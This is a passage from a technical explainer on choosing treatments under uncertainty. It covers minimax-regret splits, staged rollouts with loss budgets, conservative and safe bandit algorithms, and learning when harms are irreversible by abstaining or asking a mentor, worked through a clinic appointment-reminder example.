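If the clinics text 60% of 1,000 patients, they miss at most 120 rebookings, compared with 200 if they text everyone and 300 if they text no one.

Manski also covers the case where the baseline is uncertain. If the letter's rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the largest possible losses from the two mistakes are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the share texted is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%. The rule can also allow for gains that matter less as outcomes improve. Using a formula from Manski's *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), the share texted in the original example falls to 48% if welfare is the logarithm of the rebooking rate.

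The clinics could instead make one random choice for everybody, texting all patients with a probability of 60%. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) treats the share and the probability as the same quantity, because the average regret is the same. But with one random choice, the actual regret is either zero or the full regret from choosing wrongly, which is 0.20 or 0.30. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) averages the square of the regret, which penalises this variation. If texting would achieve 80%, the mean square regret is 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036 for the random choice and 0.12² = 0.0144 for the split.

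The rule uses only the ends of the range, so it is sensitive to them. If the clinics thought texting might achieve 95%, the share would rise to 69%, even if that possibility were far-fetched.

### Dividing each new cohort afresh

When people arrive in successive groups, the system can recalculate the share for each group as the bounds narrow. Manski calls this *adaptive* minimax regret. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates it with a school district considering a summer programme before high school. Students now complete an average of 2.7 of the four high-school grades within four years. At first, nobody knows anything about the programme's effect, so the average under it could be anything from 0 to 4.

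After a year, 90% of the students in the programme have completed a grade, so their four-year average must be at least 0.9 grades. It can be at most 3.9, because the other 10% have already lost a year. The completion rates in the next three years are 80%, 70% and 70%. The district applies the formula again for each new cohort.

| Years of results | Possible average under the programme | Share of new cohort enrolled | Cohort's actual average | Largest possible regret |
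|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% | 2.83 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% | 2.86 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% | 2.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% | 2.98 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% | 3.10 | 0 |

Manski emphasises that the district never asks one cohort to sacrifice for later ones. Each cohort gets the split that would minimise maximum regret if it were the last, and the evidence is a by-product. The split also differs from an ordinary trial because the district draws students from the whole population and follows them until the outcome that matters is known. US drug approval trials typically give a new drug to two or three thousand people, and may measure substitutes such as cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks.

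The rule can be slow to withdraw a bad candidate. Suppose the programme instead lowered the completion rate by ten points every year, for a final average of 2.3. After the first year, the possible range would be 0.7 to 3.7, and the share would rise slightly, from 32.5% to 33%, then fall to 30%, 10% and finally zero. Although the first-year result would be worse than the district's usual 80%, the rule assumes no connection between early and later grades, so a strong recovery would still count as possible. A district with good reason to expect early setbacks to persist could narrow the bounds sooner.

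### Hedging and learning

Manski's split limits the loss from a wrong choice now (*hedging*) and produces evidence for later choices (*learning*). Hedging can require a very different split from learning.

A risk-neutral decision-maker cares only about the average payoff. If she has a prior and payoffs add up in proportion, her expected result is a + d(E[b] − a), where E[b] is the candidate's expected worth. This is a straight line in d, so the best share is 100% if the candidate is worth more than the baseline on average and zero if it is worth less. If she expects texting to achieve 55%, she should text everyone, because the 60% split would achieve only 53% on average. She gains nothing by splitting unless it informs a future decision, and if the two options are exactly tied, every share does equally well.

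The chance to learn whether texting works gives her a reason to split the group. Suppose texting gets 80% of patients to rebook with probability 0.3 and 30% otherwise, for an average of 45%, and an equally large group of patients will arrive next year. Texting a share d of this year's group loses 0.05d rebookings per patient on average. If the results show whether texting works, the clinics can text next year's group only if it does, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 rebookings per patient. If texting 1% of patients is enough to find out, the expected loss is 0.0005. Texting 60% would increase the expected loss to 0.03 without providing any more useful information.

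A planner who dislikes risk may split treatments to hedge even with a prior. Manski compares this to an investor who holds several assets because each extra pound matters less to her than the last. In the earlier argument over priors, Raiffa and Schlaifer would have said that a risk-neutral planner who insists on the 60% split acts as if the probability of the 80% state were exactly 0.4, the only value at which texting and the letter have the same expected result. Manski answers that a planner can want a result close to the best in every possible state without believing any such probability.

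His best-known example makes a sharper distinction between hedging and learning than he suggests. An imaginary disease, x-pox, kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers know that exactly one of two treatments works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. Giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half survive, while giving everyone the same one saves all or none. If the treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same either way.

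Manski adds that if a second wave of patients falls ill later, splitting the first wave between the treatments reveals which one to give the second. Giving the whole first wave one treatment would reveal this too, because if those patients died, the other treatment must be the one that works. In this case, the even split's only advantage is that it hedges.

### Candidates that fail together

The x-pox hedge works because one treatment is certain to succeed where the other fails. Suppose the clinics have two designs for the text message, each achieving either 80% or 30%. If exactly one works, sending each design to half the patients guarantees a rate of 55%, which is better than the letter. If both depend on whether patients open texts from an unknown number, the even split achieves 80% or 30%, just as a single design would. Adding a third or fourth design of the same kind would not help.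 The clinics can limit the loss if texts fail only by continuing to send letters to some patients, or by finding a candidate that does not depend on text messages.

Interference can also prevent a hedge from working, as in Manski's example of climate policy. Governments could impose different carbon rules on different firms, but the emissions all reach the same atmosphere, so governments cannot confine the effects of a bad rule to the firms it covers.

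### Options that nobody receives

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the clinics could also use automated phone calls, and each option's rebooking rate depended on whether their patients prefer texts or calls.

| Option | Rate if patients prefer texts | Rate if patients prefer calls |
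|---|---|---|
| Letter | 50% | 50% |
| Text message | 80% | 30% |
| Automated call | 10% | 70% |

With only the first two options, the clinics should text 60% of patients, as before. Adding calls raises the best achievable rate for patients who prefer calls from 50% to 70%, which makes texting them a larger mistake. The best split is now 20% texts, 80% letters and no calls, with a largest regret of 0.24. Adding calls has therefore moved 40% of patients from texts to letters, even though nobody receives a call. A planner who maximised expected value under a prior would never do this, because adding calls doesn't change whether she expects texts to do better than letters.

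Manski replies that a decision-maker needs to choose reasonably from the options she has, and doesn't need to be consistent across sets of options she will never face. He would accept as rational any rule that never picks an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some, provided the rule also meets a similar condition for chances. He also points out that consistency axioms don't require a decision-maker's probabilities to be realistic.

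This is a good answer when circumstances fix the list of options, as when only two drugs exist. It is weaker when staff or another program supplies the system's options, because whoever writes the list can change how many patients get the text message by adding an option that no one will use.

### Equal treatment

The 60% split also means that patients with identical records can get different treatments, although many people think that like cases should be treated alike. Manski distinguishes equal treatment before assignment from equal treatment after it. A random split provides only the first, because everyone has the same chance of each treatment but people then receive different ones, and in the x-pox example half of them die.

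He replies that democratic societies already accept this in random tax audits, jury service, airport screening and the US green card lottery. He concedes that none of these was meant to deal with uncertainty about what works. He finds a closer comparison in clinical trials, which medical ethics permits when nobody can say which treatment is better. But a trial can stop once it has an answer, whereas a hedge exposes as many people as the formula requires. Whether those people have agreed to it is a separate question.

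Manski also shows how a planner could account for the objection by subtracting a fixed amount from welfare whenever people receive different treatments. For the clinics, this amount would be added to the split's largest regret of 0.12. The split would remain the better choice if the clinics valued equal treatment at less than 0.08, or eight rebookings per hundred patients. Above that, texting everyone would be better.

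## Limiting the losses a trial can cause

Manski's 60% split would send the new text message to 600 of every 1,000 patients from the first day. Software companies usually start with far fewer people. In *staged exposure*, also known as a phased release or staged rollout, a candidate first goes to a small random group, which grows as long as the results stay acceptable. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, give the example of Apple's App Store, which can release an update on a fixed seven-day schedule. Google Play offers developers a more flexible schedule.

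### The price of starting small

The reminder schedule gains 2,000 kept appointments a year if it works and loses 1,600 if it backfires. The clinics could give it to 1%, 5%, 25% and then 50% of patients in successive months, and to everyone after that. If it backfires and this becomes clear after three months, they will have lost about 41 appointments, compared with 400 if everyone had received it from the start. If it works, they gain about 532 fewer appointments than if everyone had received it from the start.

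If the schedule has a 0.4 probability of working, staged exposure would be expected to save 0.6 × 359 ≈ 215 appointments and lose 0.4 × 532 ≈ 213, so the two nearly cancel. The clinics would gain from staged exposure mainly if reversal were costly, or if one large loss were worse for them than several small ones with the same total.

Delays add up for companies that release thousands of features a year. Li, Mao and Bojinov observe that many firms have rollout guidelines, but that these are often too vague to produce a schedule. *Automating Staged Rollout during Software Development with Q learning* (2024) trains a program to balance the time spent delivering features against the downtime that failures cause. It reports more flexible schedules than a naive rule produces, but learning this balance doesn't by itself cap the total loss.

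### A loss budget and a tolerance

In Li, Mao and Bojinov's method, the organisation first chooses a *loss budget*, the largest total loss it will accept from the whole release, and a tolerance δ, the permitted probability of exceeding that budget. The algorithm then makes each group as large as possible within these two limits, up to half of the people available at that stage.

The loss is the total difference, over all stages, between treated units' outcomes and what those outcomes would have been under the baseline. Gains offset losses, so a candidate that helps fifty patients and harms fifty others by the same amount uses none of the loss budget.

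Their main theorem divides the tolerance among the stages. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on be the tolerances for each stage. Before each stage, the system chooses a group small enough that, if the release is still within budget, the chance of exceeding the budget by the end of the stage is at most Δₜ. If the data show that the budget is certainly gone, it treats nobody. A release that has stayed within budget so far then has a chance of at least 1 − Δₜ of remaining there, and multiplying these chances gives

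probability of staying within budget ≥ (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T),

where T is the number of stages. The system keeps its promise if this product is at least 1 − δ. Two stages at 2.5% each give an overall tolerance of 4.9%. Ten equal stages with an overall tolerance of 5% get 0.51% each.

The number of stages need not be known in advance. The tolerances can shrink with the square of the stage number, so that their total stays within the overall limit however many stages there are. For an overall 5%, the first stage gets about 3.1%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%. The system can also reserve part of the loss budget for later stages, which is useful if engineers expect to change the candidate during the trial.

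### The size of the next group

To turn the theorem into a number of patients, the system needs a model of the outcomes. The basic version assumes normal distributions. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the current estimates of the average outcome under the candidate and the baseline, v₁ and v₀ the variances of those estimates, and s₁² and s₀² the variances of individual outcomes. For a first group of m units, the total effect has mean m(μ₁ − μ₀) and variance

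m²(v₁ + v₀) + m(s₁² + s₀²).

The first term grows with m² because an error about the candidate's average effect applies to every unit. The second grows only with m because individual differences partly cancel out.

Let b be the loss budget and q the number of standard deviations that matches the stage's tolerance, which is 1.96 for 2.5%. The largest permitted group is the one for which a loss q standard deviations worse than expected just uses up the budget. Squaring this condition gives a quadratic equation:

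[q²(v₁ + v₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀)²]m² + [q²(s₁² + s₀²) − 2b(μ₁ − μ₀)]m − b² = 0.

Suppose the budget is 100, the tolerance is 2.5%, the expected effect is zero, the variances of the two estimated averages sum to 1, and the variances of individual outcomes sum to 100. The equation becomes 3.84m² + 384m − 10,000 = 0. Its positive root is 21.4, so the first group can have at most 21 units. If this were one of ten equal stages with an overall tolerance of 5%, the limit would be 13 units.

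After the first stage, the system knows how the treated units did, but it can only estimate from the control group how they would have done under the baseline. Let M be the number of units treated so far and S the sum of their outcomes. The next group can be as large as

b + S − Mμ₀ + m(μ₁ − μ₀) ≥ q√[m²v₁ + ms₁² + (m + M)²v₀ + (m + M)s₀²]

permits, which again leads to a quadratic equation in m. The table shows the next group in the example if 21 control units average zero, the variances are split equally between candidate and baseline, and the second stage also has a tolerance of 2.5%.

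| Average outcome of the first 21 treated units | Largest next group |
|---|---|
| +3 | 50 |
| +1 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 |
| −1 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 |

Even a neutral result halves the group. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out that the first 21 units caused a loss, so the system has to reserve some of the budget for it. Individual differences alone make the average of 21 outcomes vary by about 1.5, so the same candidate could easily get a second group of 20 or of 3 by chance.

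An organisation may not want gains to offset losses. The method can measure loss in other ways, such as by the worst effect across several business measures, and a clinic could choose to ignore gains. When they do not assume the normal model, Li, Mao and Bojinov use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of an extreme result using only the mean and the variance. This more cautious approach would cut the first group in the example from 21 units to 2.

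### How well the limit held

Li, Mao and Bojinov tested the algorithm on simulated releases with ten stages of 500 units, a loss budget of 500 and a tolerance of 5%. They ran each case 5,000 times.

| Simulated outcomes | Releases that exceeded the budget |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.22% |
| Normal, with each unit's two possible outcomes correlated | 1.52% |
| Yes-or-no | 1.30% |
| Heavy-tailed | 1.24% |
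| Normal, with the candidate getting worse at every stage | 18.28% |

The paper describes the candidate in the first four cases as raising outcomes by 1 on average, but the settings printed for the yes-or-no and heavy-tailed cases lower them by 1. A candidate that raised outcomes by 1 could hardly lose 500 in this simulation, because the result would have to be at least ten standard deviations below average. The simulated candidate was therefore probably harmful in all four cases, which makes the low rates more impressive. The low rates also suggest that the algorithm could have treated more units without exceeding its tolerance.

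The guarantee fails in the last case because the algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones. The reminder schedule could fail in the same way if patients take some weeks to start ignoring the messages. Sudden jumps in the variability of outcomes would cause the same problem.

When the simulated effect instead began at −2 and improved by half a point per stage, holding back some of the budget or tolerance early made the release faster overall, because more was left when the candidate became beneficial. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the release sometimes never reached half of the units. A version of Thompson sampling did not stay within the budget, and it expanded the release either too quickly at the start or too slowly later, depending on its tuning.

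They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn from group averages. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen the group sizes without an explicit budget, but their schedule roughly matched the algorithm's for a tolerance of 1% and a budget of 1,500, with only 400 of that budget available in the early stages. An organisation could use such a comparison to find out how much risk it implicitly accepted in past rollouts.

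### Exploring out of a surplus

A loss budget is a fixed sum, but an organisation may care more about staying close to its usual performance. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that needs its cash and cannot let revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any time. If the company's usual strategy, the baseline, earns μ₀ per round on average and α is the permitted fractional shortfall, the total expected reward after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, for every t. The system can risk any surplus above this floor on exploration, and each use of the baseline adds αμ₀ to the surplus.

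The Conservative UCB algorithm calculates a range of plausible averages for each option and picks the option with the highest upper end, as the standard bandit method UCB (upper confidence bound) does. Before using that option, the algorithm checks what the surplus would be if the candidates performed only as well as the lower ends of their ranges. If the surplus would become negative, it uses the baseline instead.

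Suppose the clinics apply this rule to patients who miss appointments. Letters lead 50% of them to rebook and α is 10%, so the floor is 45% and each letter adds 0.05 rebookings to the surplus. Before there is any evidence about text messages, each text counts as achieving nothing and uses 0.45 of the surplus, so the system needs nine letters for every text. At first, this is the same as a trial on 10% of patients. Once the evidence shows that texts lead at least 30% of patients to rebook, each text uses only 0.15, and a quarter of patients can get one. Once it shows at least 45%, the system can text everyone.

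With a probability the organisation chooses, Conservative UCB stays above the floor in every round. If there are K candidates and n rounds, its cumulative regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only with the logarithm of n. Ordinary UCB has regret of the order of the first term, so the second is the price of the floor. For four candidates and 10,000 patients, leaving out L and constant factors, the terms are 200 and 80.

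A simpler plan is to use the baseline until the surplus covers the most that ordinary UCB is likely to lose, and only then explore. This multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 for the clinics, raising it from 200 to 4,000. Wu and colleagues also proved that every algorithm incurs extra regret of at least the order of K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if it has to meet the floor only at the end. If rewards can change arbitrarily instead of varying around fixed averages, the extra regret they could guarantee rises to the order of KL²/(αμ₀)², and they left open whether a better algorithm exists.

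The permitted loss grows with time. After 100,000 patients, a 10% shortfall amounts to 5,000 rebookings, so the rule is unsuitable for an organisation that can bear a total loss of only 500. The floor applies to expected rewards, so actual results can fall below it by chance.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to decisions where the best option varies with the situation. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) shows that simple changes to the surplus check and the choice of option can considerably improve performance. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers a harder case, in which actions change the situation and returning to the baseline may not rebuild the surplus. For example, a rollback does not bring back patients who have blocked the clinics' number.

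### Expanding from settings known to be safe

Both methods allow some bad outcomes but limit their total. In other cases, every trial has to meet a minimum standard. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) developed SafeOpt for these cases in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It is a form of safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches a range of settings using a statistical model of how the outcome changes from one setting to the next. They applied it to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a badly chosen setting could cause pain.

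SafeOpt needs at least one setting already known to be safe and a limit on how fast the average outcome can change between settings, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the clinics send reminders 24 hours before an appointment, are confident that at least 80% of patients attend, and will not accept average attendance below 74%. If moving the reminder by an hour changes attendance by at most half a percentage point, then every time from 12 to 36 hours before the appointment is safe. After some trials at 36 hours, they may be confident of at least 78% attendance there, which makes times up to 44 hours safe as well. Within the safe range, SafeOpt tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might extend the range.

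If SafeOpt's assumptions hold, then with a chosen probability every setting it tests meets the standard, and it eventually finds a setting within ε of the best it can reach safely. The number of trials the theorem requires grows with the number of reachable settings and at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε requires at least four times as many trials.

The best setting SafeOpt can reach may not be the best overall. If reminders worked best 72 hours ahead but attendance fell below 74% when they were sent 50 hours ahead, SafeOpt might never reach the 72-hour setting. If it settled for 82% attendance when 85% was possible, the clinics would lose 3,000 appointments for every 100,000 patients, and the cumulative regret would keep growing as long as they used the system. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this problem, but only by making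 stronger assumptions about the initial safe settings.

SafeOpt's safety guarantee also depends on a bound on the unknown curve's RKHS norm, a measure of its overall complexity. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently have no way to derive this bound from what they usually know, and experiments show significant safety violations when the bound is wrong. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports that all the applications known to its authors chose the bound by rules of thumb, which may work well but invalidate the guarantee.

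At least two methods avoid this problem. The one in the automotive study needs only the Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses a deliberately high estimate of the complexity, computed from the data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. A Lipschitz constant is easier to discuss with an expert than an RKHS norm, but it can also be wrong. If an hour's change could really move attendance by a point, the trial at 36 hours might have reduced attendance to 68%.

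### Twenty trials and one limit

An organisation that limits each trial's losses separately can still lose more in total than it can afford. If twenty independent trials each have a 5% chance of exceeding their budgets, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Whether the total is tolerable depends on which losses occur together.

Suppose twenty candidates each get a first group of 21 units, as in the example above, and the organisation can bear a total loss of 500. Each trial alone has a 2.4% chance of losing more than 100.

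| Correlation between the candidates' effects | Chance that the total loss exceeds 500 | Largest group per trial that keeps this chance at 2.5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 8.6% | 13 |
| 1 | 14.2% | 10 |

Individual differences partly cancel across trials, but shared causes of failure don't, and they matter more as the groups grow. Uncertainty about the candidate's average effect accounts for 17% of the variance in a trial's loss with 21 units, and half of it with 100. A portfolio that looks safe in its first stage can therefore become dangerous later, even if every trial follows its own schedule.

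One response is to give each trial a twentieth of the total, or 25. With a tolerance of 2.5%, however, the equation then allows only one unit in the first group. A budget shared by all the trials allows 10 units in each, even if their effects are perfectly correlated, because it accounts for individual differences cancelling out.

The theorem of Li, Mao and Bojinov can support a shared budget. Its proof works for any definition of loss, provided that a stage in which nobody is treated has zero loss. A stage could therefore be one round of all twenty trials, with their combined loss counted against the budget. The organisation would need to extend the quadratic equation, because it describes only one candidate, and estimate the correlations. If the correlations are unknown, it can use the bottom row of the table, but the trials will be slower.

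*Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to share a limit across candidates. The system picks an option at random in each round, with probabilities set so that the expected reward is at least that of the default. A promising candidate's expected gain can therefore offset the expected loss from trying a poor one. If one candidate is expected to gain 2 relative to the default and another to lose 1, the system can pick the second with a probability of two thirds.

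The order of the trials then matters. If a system first tested all its promising candidates on their own, it might find that every one was worse than the default and have nothing left to offset the expected loss from testing the others. Mixing a poor candidate with a promising one from the start gives the system a chance to discover that the poor one is actually better than the default. Once any candidate turns out to be better than the default, the system can use it to offset the expected loss from testing all the rest. If the poor candidates can be ranked so that each is at least as likely as the next to exceed any given reward, the algorithm of Bahar and colleagues quickly finds a nearly optimal plan, even for many candidates.

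The model assumes that the candidates' rewards are independent and that trying a candidate once reveals its reward exactly. The limit applies only to averages, so it doesn't protect against candidates that fail together.

### Losses the limits can miss

These calculations assume that the size of losses is predictable. Suppose one patient in 1,000 suffers a harm equal to 1,000 missed appointments. A pilot with 100 patients has a 90% chance of including no such case, in which case it would greatly underestimate the variance. The first group of 21 would then have a 2% chance of losing at least ten times its budget of 100. If no finite number can represent the harm, a loss budget cannot be set.

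The system also needs data on losses before it chooses the next group. If outcomes take a month to arrive and the clinics start a new group every week, four groups begin before the first results are available. All four have to fit within the original 21 units, which allows about five patients per group. A release schedule therefore can't safely add groups much faster than the slowest important outcome arrives.

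Harm may also reach people outside the treated group. If the new reminders prompt so many calls that the booking line jams, patients in the control group will miss appointments too. The comparison between the groups will then understate the damage, and the algorithm will overestimate how much of its budget is left.

Finally, all three methods rely on a safe option to return to. A new service may have no baseline with a known record, and an old baseline can deteriorate. If the letter's success rate fell from 50% to 44%, sending more letters would reduce the surplus over the old 45% floor. Wu and colleagues show that their method can learn an unknown baseline rate with little extra loss, but they assume the rate stays constant during that time.

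## When one trial can do irreparable harm

Unlike a missed appointment, which the patient can rebook, a death is an *irreparable harm*, a loss that no later action can make good. Suppose the clinics want their system to tell patients which medicines to stop taking before an operation. The advice would be right for most people, but it could kill someone with a rare combination of illnesses. The baseline is a letter asking the patient to phone a pharmacist.

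### What the usual guarantees assume

Bandit algorithms typically guarantee that cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret shrinks towards zero. This works because the loss from each mistake is limited. If the worst mistake loses 1, a system can make 1,000 mistakes while it learns and lose at most 0.001 per round on average over a million rounds. If a single mistake can lose a million, one is enough to raise the average over those rounds to 1. Loss budgets and conservative bandits also need a limit on how much the next trial can lose.

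When a program's actions change its own situation, researchers usually assume either that it restarts after each attempt, as in a game, or that it can return to any state from any other. Some guarantees avoid both assumptions by comparing the program only with the best it could do from its current state. By this measure, a program scores perfectly after a mistake so harmful that its later actions make no difference.

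Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A system faces two actions that it has never tried and cannot tell apart. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to 0.

Suppose the system picks the left-hand action with probability p. If that action leads to Hell, the chance of ruin is p, and if the right-hand action does, it is 1 − p. At least one of these is 50% or more, so no rule can keep the risk below 50% in both cases. Over T rounds, the system's expected loss in the worse case is at least (T − 1)/2. Starting with a small trial doesn't help, because the first trial is the irreversible step.

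The system needs something that lets it avoid a harmful action without trying it first, such as advance knowledge of the danger, a safe option combined with experience of similar cases, or someone to ask.

### Acting or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that has a safe option but nobody to ask for help. In each round it sees a case, described by n numerical features, and either acts or abstains. They call acting "committing", which here means acting on one case, not adopting something for everyone. In the clinics' example, the system acts by sending its own advice and abstains by sending the letter.

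Abstaining always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. A case's unfamiliarity is its distance from a typical case, where acting is known to be beneficial. The rewards from acting on two cases differ by at most L times the distance between them, so similar cases have similar rewards. The system sees a noisy version of the reward when it acts but learns nothing about acting when it abstains, so waiting has no quasi-option value.

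The first of two impossibility results concerns a system that always acts on its first case, as standard bandit algorithms do by first trying every option once. Suppose that, for every r above 1, the chance that a patient is at least a distance r from the typical one is 1/r, and that acting on a patient at distance r gives a reward of 1 − Lr.

- Abstaining would earn 0, so the expected regret on the first patient is at least L times the average distance, minus 1.
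- Half of all patients are at a distance between 1 and 2, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on.
- These bands add at least ½ × 1, ¼ × 2 and ⅛ × 4 to the average distance, which is ½ each time.
- There are infinitely many bands, so the average distance is infinite, and so is the expected regret.

The same argument holds for any distribution of cases with an infinite average distance. Liaw and Plaut add that it also holds if the system acts on the first case only with some fixed probability, or abstains for a fixed number of rounds first. An infinite average is a mathematical extreme, but the example also shows why the danger is easy to overlook. If L is 1, half of all first trials lose less than 1, so an organisation's records could contain many incautious trials that went well.

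The second result shows that caution can't always help. Suppose the system will see T patients, each at a distance T from the typical one. In a good world, acting always earns 1. In a bad world, acting earns 1 − L × distance, which is 1 − LT for each of these patients. Both worlds fit the assumptions, and a fair coin decides which one is real.

- Until the system first acts, it sees the same thing in both worlds. The probability q that it ever acts is therefore the same in both.
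- If it never acts, it loses T in the good world and nothing in the bad one, for an average of T/2.
- If it acts even once, it loses at least LT − 1 in the bad world, for an average of at least (LT − 1)/2.
- Its expected regret is therefore at least q(LT − 1)/2 + (1 − q)T/2. This is a weighted average, so it can't be less than the smaller of the two amounts.

Both amounts grow linearly with T, so in at least one of the two worlds the average regret per patient does not approach zero. With L = 1 and 1,000 patients, the amounts are 499.5 and 500, so the system loses about half a unit per patient whether its policy is bold or cautious.

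### A trusted region

Cautious learning is possible between these extremes, where some cases are familiar and others are not. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the typical case. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of T, which is 9.2 for 10,000 patients and 13.8 for a million. If L is 1, acting on one patient in the smaller region loses little more than 9, which the system can recover over 10,000 patients.

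The algorithm divides the region into cubes with side length T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average of the results in each. It acts on the cases in a cube until even the highest plausible average reward there is below zero, then abstains in that cube permanently. It always abstains outside the region.

Let P(r) be the probability that a case is at least a distance r from the typical one. If cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

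T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(ln T),

leaving out constants that depend on L and the noise. The first term covers what the system loses while learning inside the region, and the second covers the gains it forgoes outside. Both grow more slowly than T. The second can shrink very slowly as a share of T, however. In the example with P(r) = 1/r, the system still abstains on about 7% of cases when it plans for a million patients.

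The first term gets much worse as the number of features grows. Without the logarithm, it is T^(−1/(n+2)) per patient, which falls to 0.1 after 1,000 patients with one feature, 10,000 with two, and a trillion with ten. The logarithm raises the number of patients needed, and a patient's medical history has far more than ten features. The guarantee is therefore useful only if someone can summarise unfamiliarity in a few numbers.

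Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations with one feature and up to 500,000 rounds. They compared their algorithm with a standard bandit algorithm for similar cases, with always acting, and with always abstaining. The last column of the table is calculated from their set-up.

| Reward from acting | Distribution of cases | Standard algorithm | Cautious algorithm | Loss per case from always abstaining |
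|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every case | Normal | Good | Good | 1 |
| 1 for every case | Heavy-tailed | Good | Good | 1 |
| 1 − distance | Normal | Good | Good | 0.18 |
| 1 − distance | Heavy-tailed | Very poor | Good | 0.28 |

Caution was needed only in the last row, where unfamiliar cases were common and acting on them was ruinous. It did little harm elsewhere. In the second row, for example, the algorithm abstained needlessly on about 5% of cases. Liaw and Plaut found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that suited the comparison, so the simulations show that some caution is better than none, but not that this kind is the best.

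The algorithm needs to know L and assumes that rewards change smoothly. A medicine that is safe up to a certain level of kidney function and deadly just beyond it would break this assumption. Liaw and Plaut point out that their model contains no loss that is irreparable in every sense, because a long enough horizon can make up for any finite loss. Inside the trusted region, the algorithm treats every loss as bearable. For a clinic whose advice could kill even a fairly typical patient, the region would have to be much smaller than the formula gives.

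### Asking a mentor

The clinics have pharmacists, so the system could ask one about an unfamiliar patient instead of abstaining. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when such a system can avoid catastrophe. It measures safety in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe with each patient has a 37% chance of avoiding it across 1,000 patients. A low average risk is therefore not enough, and the total risk has to approach zero.

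The theory makes several assumptions about the mentor and about what the system knows:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and, when asked, shows the system what she would do in the present case.
- Her advice carries over to similar cases. If the system copies what she did for another patient at a distance r, this changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × r.
- The system knows a set of policies that includes hers, and the set is simple enough to learn from examples.

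The mentor does not have to be perfect, but the guarantee only compares the system with her. If her advice would eventually kill someone, the system's may too. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor is available.

Without the third assumption, a system that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible cases into many sections and chooses the safe action in each at random, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million patients, L is 1, and the system asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the system guesses wrong for about half of their patients. Each wrong guess carries an average risk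 of only 1 in 40,000, because there is a limit on how fast risk changes between similar cases. But with about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

The outlook is much better if the mentor's policy can be learned. The algorithm trains an ordinary prediction program to predict what the mentor would do, and asks her at random intervals to keep the predictions accurate. Before following a prediction, it looks for the nearest earlier case in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If that case is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor.

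The total risk can approach zero because the predictor makes few mistakes and the distance check keeps the added risk from each one small. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues set the permitted distance to T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of mistakes then grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)), while the added risk from each shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+2)), so the total added risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows these rates for one feature, without constants or logarithms.

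| Rounds | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Requests for help | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 0.1% |

The system must know the number of rounds when it sets the permitted distance, or start again with a smaller distance each time the number of rounds doubles. As with abstention, extra features are a serious problem. With ten features and 100 million rounds, the system would ask in roughly 43% of rounds under the same formula.

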